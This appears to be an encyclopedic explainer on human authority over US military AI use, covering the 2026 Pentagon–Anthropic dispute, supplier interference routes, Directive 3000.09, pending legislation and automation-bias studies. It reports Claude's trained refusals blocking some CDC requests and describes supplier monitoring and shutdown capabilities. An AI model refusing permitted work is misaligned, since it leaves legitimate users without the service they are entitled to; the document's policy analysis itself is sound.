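# Human Authority over Military Decisions and AI Suppliers' Promises Not to Interfere with Command

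## Who commands, who supplies, and what a supplier could interfere with

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that private companies design, train and in some cases host. Staff use them to search intelligence reports, label vehicles in drone video, plan operations and propose targets. Some of these systems recognise objects in images. Others are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, both run on large language models.

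This reliance on private suppliers raises two questions. The first is whether a human commander still decides on the use of force when software finds the target and ranks the options. The second is whether the supplier can limit, alter or switch off software the commander relies on. Both were disputed publicly in the United States in early 2026, when the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) disagreed with Anthropic over two restrictions in the company's terms. Most of the public documents on the subject come from that dispute and its aftermath.

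### The chain of command

A soldier who fires on an order acts on the authority of the officer who gave it, who acts under a more senior officer, and so on up to the head of government. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump's directive of June 5, 2026 on AI in national security, describes this chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. On a plain reading, neither a model nor a company can be part of the chain, because its members must be individuals. They must also be properly designated, which excludes a vendor's engineer, however well that engineer understands the software. The objective must also be lawful.

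Responsibility for force follows the chain of command because people who receive authority from a superior must answer to that superior for how they use it. If a strike kills the wrong people, investigators can ask who ordered it and on what information, and a superior can discipline or dismiss that person. International criminal law can also hold commanders liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Voters can remove the leader at the top. None of these measures work on software, and few work on a vendor's staff, who hold no military rank and answer to an employer.

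The Trump administration reasoned similarly when it traced public trust in the military to an unbroken chain from the democratic process down to the people who carry out a mission. But the sentence in NSPM-11 under which commanders "remain responsible and accountable" covers only the obligations in the same paragraph, which concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, governs how much human judgment a strike requires.

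### Three powers in one argument

Arguments about who "controls" military AI often confuse three powers that different people can hold. The first is the power to decide on force, i.e., whether to attack this target, now, with this weapon. The second is the power to decide what a tool may be used for, which legislators, officials or the parties to a contract exercise in advance and in general terms. The third is control over whether the tool works when someone tries to use it. Suppose a firm leases trucks to an army on condition that nobody uses them to carry prisoners. The firm has a say in permitted use. If it can stop the engines from its head office, it also controls whether the trucks work, but it still cannot order a convoy to move.

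The dispute of February 2026 shows how easily people confuse a model's permitted use, the power to decide on force, and the model's function. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, reproduces the main statements. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass spying on Americans. Those bans concern permitted use, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which is the power to decide on force. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, then wrote a memorandum warning that Anthropic might try to interfere with the model's function by disabling it or changing its behaviour during a military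 operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

The confusion was partly understandable, because one power can turn into another. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. On that account, a general rule about permitted use would have become a company decision about a particular operation. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but the offer of case-by-case exceptions explains why an official might have heard a demand for a veto.

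The effect of a supplier's restriction also depends on whether the commander has another tool to turn to. Restricting one of five available models has little effect, but a restriction on the only one may determine what a commander can do that day, however the contract describes it. Michael acknowledged that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor", in remarks that appear in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

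### From the developer to the command post

The system in that explainer grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 under the official name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. The project was meant to have software search drone and satellite footage for people and objects of interest, since the military had far more cameras than analysts. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested against its involvement. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts how Palantir, a data analytics company, took Google's place. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a platform that gathers intelligence from many sensors on one map and helps staff plan strikes.

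Claude reached that platform through several companies. Anthropic trains the model, Amazon Web Services supplies the cloud computing, and Palantir is the integrator, the contractor that builds another company's model into a military system. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that Claude would run inside Palantir's AI Platform, in a Palantir environment that the Defense Department had accredited for secret information. The Maven Smart System uses language models through the AI Platform. An analyst in a command post types a question into Maven and gets an answer that Claude generated.

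The Pentagon gets AI both directly from developers and through other companies. Palantir holds the Pentagon contract for Maven, whose ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS, and a Pentagon office has paid for the Maven Smart System's licences. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the platform, although taxpayers funded its development. The integrators that put Claude on their platforms for the Pentagon first agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and the military then used the model on those terms. Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, signed in July 2025, for up to $200 million over two years. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) list OpenAI, Google and xAI as the other developers that the Pentagon engaged that month. They also describe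 a 2022 cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, that the department split among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

So a commander may depend on a company that has no contract with the commander's own service for the system in question, and information can be distorted as it passes along the chain. One of the Pentagon's grievances was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised the question with a software vendor, and Michael's declaration gave the court the department's version. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted the model's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

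The model's developer is only one of the suppliers in this chain whose conduct matters. A dispute with Palantir or the cloud host could in principle disrupt the same analyst's work, although the public argument has been almost entirely about Anthropic.

### Three routes of interference

A supplier can affect a military user by contract, by technical means, or through the behaviour that it trained into the model.

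The contractual route is to set use restrictions, terms that bar certain uses. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but the two bans remained. The California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technologically nor see directly how the department used the model. Such a restriction is effective only as far as the customer keeps to it or fears the legal consequences of a breach. Hegseth wanted the opposite, an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. A supplier can also decline to sell, as Google did when it left Maven. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the whole approach "regulation by contract" and judges it "profoundly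 inadequate".

A supplier can interfere technically by cutting off access to a model, replacing it with a different version, or blocking individual requests with filters and monitoring. The filters, the monitoring and the staff who run them make up the supplier's safety stack. What a supplier can do depends largely on where the model runs and who holds the controls. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that, once a model is in the department's systems, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.

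Updates are harder to dismiss as a way for a supplier to interfere. Each new Claude is a newly trained model that completely replaces the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test it before use. In the other lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government. In response to the point that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch", the judges said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour afresh in each version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", a passage that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes. A military that wants current models must keep accepting new ones from the same developer. Testing reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because testers can try only a sample of the situations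 in which people will use the model.

The remaining way a supplier could interfere is through the model's trained behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude not to help with tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. Claude refuses requests that conflict with this training. Nobody at the company makes that decision at the time, and the company may never learn of it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit counted it against Anthropic that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. The California court observed that nothing in its record showed the health agency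 suspecting malice or even negligence. Both can be true, since an unintended refusal still leaves the user without an answer. A developer can also adjust a model's behaviour in the customer's favour. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* presents models that Anthropic built on feedback from government users.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The effect of a failure or refusal depends on what the software does. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System. Its computer-vision models mark a possible target in live video with a yellow box. When a user selects the target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.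 According to CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Toh and Ayoub describe heavy Pentagon investment in drones that can keep striking targets after they lose contact with their operators. Such a drone meets the definition if it selects its next target after losing contact, but arguably not if it only completes an attack on a target its operator had already chosen. With an autonomous weapon, a human still makes a decision, but earlier, when activating the weapon and setting its limits.

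US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The meaning of the term is disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, regards the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap. Some projects are hard to classify. In a Pentagon contest that opened in January 2026, one team planned to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. The model would not choose targets, but a translation error could send the swarm to the wrong place.

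Anthropic's ban covered a use in which Claude, in the D.C. Circuit's words, "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches the strike. It did not bar Claude from helping the staff who plan strikes.

### Chronology

- 2018: Google leaves Project Maven after employees protest.
- November 2024: Anthropic and Palantir announce Claude's arrival on classified networks.
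- July 2025: The Pentagon signs agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- January 9, 2026: Hegseth orders any-lawful-use clauses into AI contracts.
- February 27, 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- March 3, 2026: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier on security grounds.
- June 5, 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11.
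- August 27, 2026: The California court rules against the government on a designation under one statute.
- September 25, 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds Anthropic's exclusion under another.
- September 30, 2026: Hegseth announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*.
- October 26, 2026: Toh and Mullins write that it is still unclear whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement for Claude.

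## US rules requiring human judgment over the use of force

The main US rule on how much human judgment the use of weapons requires is a Pentagon policy. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds the department's own organisations, including the services that buy weapons and the combatant commands that fight with them, but not suppliers. Congress has not written the directive's central standard into law, so the department can change it alone.

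### What the standard requires

The directive's central standard requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Neither provision requires a person to approve each shot, and under the directive's definition, an autonomous weapon needs no such approval once activated.

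Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026, however, a Defense Department official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That claim is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

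The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", and there is a practical reason to leave the word open. A ship's gun firing at incoming missiles has seconds to act, while the operator of a drone circling over a road may have half an hour to decide. Requiring approval of every shot would make the gun useless, but a rule loose enough for the gun would be too loose for the drone. The drawback is that the officials who apply the standard also decide what it means, so an outsider would struggle to show that they had breached it.

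Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear steps to turn functions on and off. The department must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, including those in which an enemy is trying to defeat it. The directive still accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target, because minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

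### Senior review and the waiver

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

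At the early review, officials verify that the design lets commanders exercise judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the later review, they need results from tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, a full legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

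Formal development starts fairly late. In smaller programmes it follows the preliminary design review, so engineers can build and try out early versions before any senior official has approved the weapon. Fielding is defined broadly and includes sending a prototype into real operations, whatever purchasing route the service used.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, although the human-judgment standard still applies to them:

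- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision, by firing at objects rather than people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

A weapon must go through review and approval again if the service changes its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets so much that it falls outside the original approval. If a weapon were built around a supplier's model such as Claude, someone in the department would have to judge whether each new version differed enough to need new approval. Even a smaller software change requires testing to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features.

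In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews. The one-sentence waiver provision does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish the waiver. Formally, a waiver removes only the reviews. The department must still design the weapon to allow appropriate judgment, but senior officials lose their means of finding out whether it does.

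Congress responded by requiring the secretary of defense to notify it of waivers. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, adds this requirement to title 10, the part of the federal code on the armed forces. Once notified, lawmakers can ask questions or withhold money, but the notification does not by itself stop the waiver.

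### A drone sent after one type of vehicle

Suppose a commander launches an armed drone set to strike any missile truck of a particular model that it finds in a marked area during the next hour. The commander has chosen the model, the area and the time, but has not seen any of the trucks.

Whether the drone is an autonomous weapon depends on who selected the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense glossary gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a target group, but excludes "a specific type of target, such as a particular model of tank". A commander who names only a model of truck has therefore not selected a target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects each truck itself. Adding a video link and a stop button would make it an operator-supervised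 autonomous weapon, which is still autonomous. If the commander had instead sent the drone after four particular trucks parked at a crossroads, it would have been semi-autonomous.

None of the exemptions covers a drone sent out to find and attack targets, because it uses lethal force and isn't defending a base, a ship or another drone. The weapon would need both senior approvals, unless the deputy secretary waived them. These approvals cover the weapon and its intended uses, not individual missions. Once officials grant them, the directive lets a commander send the drone out within the approved limits as often as the commander sees fit.

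The commander must exercise human judgment at launch by considering whether anyone other than the enemy drives that model of truck, whether civilians live or travel in the area, and whether the answers will still be right in fifty minutes. If the operator then loses contact, the drone may keep attacking, provided the reviewers approved operating that way. At the end of the hour, it must stop or obtain new input.

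The directive sets no maximum time or area, so the limits could be much wider than in this example. The same drone could hunt for a day across a whole province if the commander intended that and the officials had approved it. The definition also does not distinguish a missile truck, which only an army owns, from a pickup that farmers and militias both drive. If the target were the pickup, protection for farmers would have to come from the law of war, the legal review and the reviewers' check on risks to non-targets. A commander could reasonably argue that naming the missile truck for one hour was an exercise of judgment. That argument is much harder to make for naming the pickup for a day, but the directive's test in both cases is whether the level of judgment was "appropriate".

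### Software that only recommends targets

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not require senior review of software that attacks an enemy's networks without further orders. It also excludes unarmed platforms and mines, although a mine, once laid, detonates without any further decision by a person. For large language models, the most important exclusion is for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

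The directive is hard to apply to the Maven Smart System, which proposes targets and weapons for a person to approve. Maven could be considered an information tool, separate from the aircraft and its bombs, and therefore outside the directive. It could also be considered part of a weapon system. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank those the operator has selected. Under this second reading, the design standard and the testing rules would apply, but the senior review would not, because a person selects the target. The directive does not settle which reading is correct, since it takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms.

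CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing the gap by treating software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The argument is strongest when the software selects the targets. When it only suggests them, the argument depends on how much the operator contributes to the decision in practice, which a definition cannot establish.

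For now, software that the directive does not cover comes under the department's AI Ethical Principles of 2020, which the directive reproduces. They require personnel to use appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for AI capabilities. They also call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but they do not set up a review like the one for autonomous weapons.

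### The overdue rewrite

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the secretary of defense 90 days from June 5, 2026, or until September 3, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by December 9, 2026. It may have finished one without releasing it, although the fiscal 2024 defense act requires the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. On the public record, the 2023 text remains in force.

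The order worried some Democrats. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth asking what the department was considering, and told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz, who had overseen the previous update, was less worried. He trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and said the current text had been written to adapt to new technology. But even if a drone reliably hits every truck of the right model, someone still has to decide whether those trucks should be hit.

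Tan argued in July that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. Even a small update could have large effects. If the department dropped the line excluding "a specific type of target" from specific target groups, the truck-hunting drone would become semi-autonomous and no longer need senior approval, without any change to the sentence about human judgment. For anyone comparing a future version with the present one, the glossary and exemptions are therefore a better place to start than the statement of policy.

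### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would change

While the rewrite was overdue, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed weapons. Peniston reported that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up a component command.

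Plans for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command so far mostly concern who builds and buys weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of November 30 from the officials setting up the command. They intend to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command working at a basic level by October 1, 2027. Its mission is to bring the armed forces and industry together to produce affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. As Vincent reports it, the memorandum does not address who approves a strike.

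That does not change who has authority over the use of force. The directive requires every combatant commander to use autonomous weapons as they were designed, tested and approved. If modifying an exempt weapon or using it in a different way would require senior review, commanders must not allow it without that review. The new commander would have the same duties. A four-star officer whose job is to spread autonomous weapons would have more influence over what other commanders have available, but this influence would not give the officer the power to order an attack.

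The change in development could matter more. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army and Navy use to equip their own forces. The directive requires the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies to submit weapons for senior review. It doesn't name the new command, which did not exist when it was written. The general policy would still cover the command because it applies to all combatant commands, but a careful revision would specify which officer must submit the command's weapons for review.

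According to Vincent, a new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and the officials planned to discuss the extra powers with lawmakers by the end of December. They wrote that if Congress passed no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command would then begin with powers delegated by the secretary, who could also withdraw them.

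### The Senate committee's proposal

Congress had been considering autonomous weapons since the summer in the annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The draft would make both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing senior review process legal requirements. It would also require the department to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

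The committee did not define human judgment, but it listed what a system must have: supervision by human operators, a means of intervening or ending an attack, a fail-safe way to take manual control, and enough data for controllers to monitor it. The department would also have to keep records of the data and logic used to select each target. Those records might improve accountability more than the general standard, because an investigator could use them to reconstruct why the drone classified one truck as a missile carrier and ignored another.

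An incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, so Congress might be giving the work to an office that could not do it.

The phrase about ultimate responsibility is associated with Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported his amendment to the bill in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. Responsibility differs from judgment. An officer can be responsible for a strike that a machine selected and the officer never examined, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happened while the captain slept. A law that secured only responsibility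 would determine who is held accountable afterwards without ensuring that anyone had thought about the target.

Two provisions of the draft go beyond weapon systems. According to NOTUS, one would stop the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. That would cover planning software such as Maven whether or not it counts as a weapon system. The other would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would not bar AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had proposed, so a president could still receive a list of targets drawn up by software.

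The draft supports the use of autonomous weapons, urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and recommending a separate robotics command. Most of the language on autonomy came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the bill's base text. The draft would mainly strengthen supervision of the truck-hunting drone. A commander could still send it to attack a type of vehicle without approving each strike, but if jamming cut the link for the whole hour, the department would have to explain how an operator could supervise it or step in.

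Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy could be outdated six months after its adoption. This is a fair objection to writing detailed technical rules into a statute. It applies less to the requirement that a person decide on the use of force, because that requirement does not depend on the current state of software. Horowitz named the requirement as an area where Congress could make a difference.

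### Two stricter bills

On June 8, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, known as the HALO Act. Its wording is stronger than the directive's "allow". A weapon's design and controls would have to *require* a designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The commander would be accountable for each attack, or each class of attacks, however much AI contributed to it.

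The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. This could be a general hundreds of miles from the operation, who can set limits for a class of attacks but can hardly judge every target. If the bill had instead named the officer who orders the mission, the person best placed to know the facts would be accountable.

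The HALO Act would cover weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets, including semi-autonomous ones. With some exceptions, these systems would need the senior reviews that semi-autonomous weapons do not currently need. The bill would also bind the department to its AI Ethical Principles as they stood on January 1, 2025, and require 30 days' public notice before a revision took effect. A secretary could still revise the principles, but doing so would not loosen the statutory requirement.

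Under the bill's rule on lost communications, an uncrewed weapon that loses its link must not select and attack individual targets, groups, "or general classes or specific types of targets" that an authorised operator has not previously selected. On one reading, the drone may continue because the operator selected a type of truck. On a stricter reading, it may not, because nobody selected the individual truck it is about to hit. The drafters probably wanted the stricter result, given the bill's insistence on a commander's control, but a lawyer for the department could defend the first. Enemies routinely jam drones, so this ambiguity would soon matter in practice.

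The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4656, which Gillibrand introduced on June 2, would regulate the department's use and purchase of AI. It would create a category of "high-consequence" applications that expressly includes autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before the military used such an application in operations, an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to certify in writing that it had passed suitable testing, legal review and other checks. Maven's targeting functions would need this certification whether or not Maven counts as a weapon.

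Congress would receive notice 15 days before the first deployment of a category of application, including the names or positions of the people accountable for its decisions. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could instead give notice up to 48 hours after deployment. Lawmakers would therefore usually learn of the truck-hunting drone before its first use, but only as part of a category, and they would not be notified of each mission.

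The bill defines a "covered contract" broadly, as any contract, order or other agreement to develop, train, fine-tune, evaluate, host, integrate or provide an AI model or system for the department. This would cover Palantir's work as integrator and Amazon's as cloud host, as well as the model developer's. The bill defines a "covered contractor" more narrowly, as a company that develops or provides a frontier model that the secretary has designated as significant for national security. The incidents it defines include theft of a model, tampering with its safety filters or update mechanism, and worrying behaviour that nobody had disclosed to the department. These definitions concern the supplier's product more than the commander's judgment, and would matter most to the question of whether suppliers can interfere with command.

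A milder bipartisan Senate bill from October would direct the secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### Where the legislation stood in December 2026

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on July 22. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what its chairman, Roger Wicker, and Reed called negotiated text, drawn from that version and the committee's own. On the same day the House produced a different bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its procurement and research titles contain sections on autonomy for uncrewed ships, autonomous defenses against small drones, and corridors for testing drones. The section headings in those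 titles suggest an effort to obtain and test such systems. None is about a general rule on human judgment, though such a rule would more naturally appear in the later titles on department policy.

The deal then appeared to collapse. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes Politico's report that the House and Senate had taken the unprecedented step of introducing competing versions within hours of each other. Early on December 9, it was unclear why they had split or how they would reconcile the two bills. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) also reports separate House and Senate versions.

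As of December 9, the Senate committee's rules on supervision, targeting records and nuclear launch were still proposals. The reporting duty for waivers did not depend on the new bill. Until Congress agrees on more rules, Hegseth can revise the human-judgment standard by reissuing the directive, and the president has already told him to do so.

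## Whether the person who approves a strike really decides

When staff use the Maven Smart System as CSIS describes it, a person picks the weapon and orders the strike. That satisfies the usual demand for a human in the loop, but the approval may be a decision or a formality, and a log of approvals would not show which. Officers are deciding if they have studied the evidence, can ask for more and can refuse without penalty. They are mostly passing on what the software proposed if they have a minute, see only its summary and must keep pace with a bombing plan.

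Directive 3000.09's test of "appropriate" human judgment does little to separate them. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, argues that neither policy nor law has dealt adequately with what decision-support systems mean for civilians.

### The steps of a targeting decision

American and allied forces often describe targeting as a cycle of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, uses this version in an article on AI-derived strikes. The fourth step, "target", covers several judgments, which the table below lists separately.

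| Step | What staff must settle | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Where something of military value might be | Searches video, images and reports, and marks objects |
| Identify | What the object is, and whether it is still a military target | Matches it against databases and gives a confidence score |
| Assess collateral damage | How many civilians the strike would probably harm | Models the blast and estimates who is nearby |
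| Legal review | Whether the attack would be lawful and within the rules of engagement | Drafts a justification |
| Approve | Whether to attack, when and with what | Ranks targets and weapons |
| Strike and assess | Whether the weapon hit what the commander intended | Passes on coordinates and compares images |

The legal review applies three rules from the law of war. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

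Maven contributes to several of these steps. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. An Air Force Times article on the campaign reports that Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

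Each step is supposed to check the one before it, but the checks are independent only if they draw on different information. Suppose a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks. The software proposes it as a target, the damage estimate assumes soldiers inside, and the draft justification describes an attack on a barracks. The commander then receives three documents that agree only because they all repeat the same wrong entry. Paper files could produce the same result, but more slowly, and they would pass through more people who might know the entry was wrong.

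### How long a reviewer has

In a hypothetical example, ten reviewers are on duty for 24 hours, and each target needs one reviewer. Together they have 240 hours, which gives them 14.4 minutes per target if the software proposes 1,000 targets and about 86 seconds if it proposes 10,000.

A reviewer with 14 minutes can open a recent satellite image, compare it with the file and telephone the analyst who wrote the entry, while a reviewer with 86 seconds can read a summary. Requiring two people to examine each target separately would cut the 86 seconds to 43, as would letting reviewers work 12-hour shifts; either change alone would have this effect.

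More accurate software does not necessarily help. If 5% of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the reviewers have 50 errors to catch. If a better system gets 2% of its 10,000 proposals wrong, they have 200 errors to catch, with a tenth of the time for each target.

The reviewers could instead sort the list. If they gave 30 seconds to each of 9,000 apparently simple cases, they would have almost ten minutes for each of the remaining 1,000. This is a sensible use of limited time, provided the sorting identifies the difficult cases. A school wrongly listed in the database as a barracks would look simple and get only 30 seconds.

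Real staffs differ from this example because many of their targets come from lists that analysts prepared months or years earlier. Estimating how long people spent reviewing each of the more than 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran therefore requires knowing how many people reviewed them and when they started.

### Experiments on deferring to a machine

Even a reviewer with enough time may go along with the software. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for it.

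*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who oversaw the directive's 2023 update.) The researchers surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

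People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time on an algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. The advice was sometimes correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these rates measure deference better than error.

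In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured error directly by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These figures include trials where the advice was right. When it was wrong, the predicted error rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

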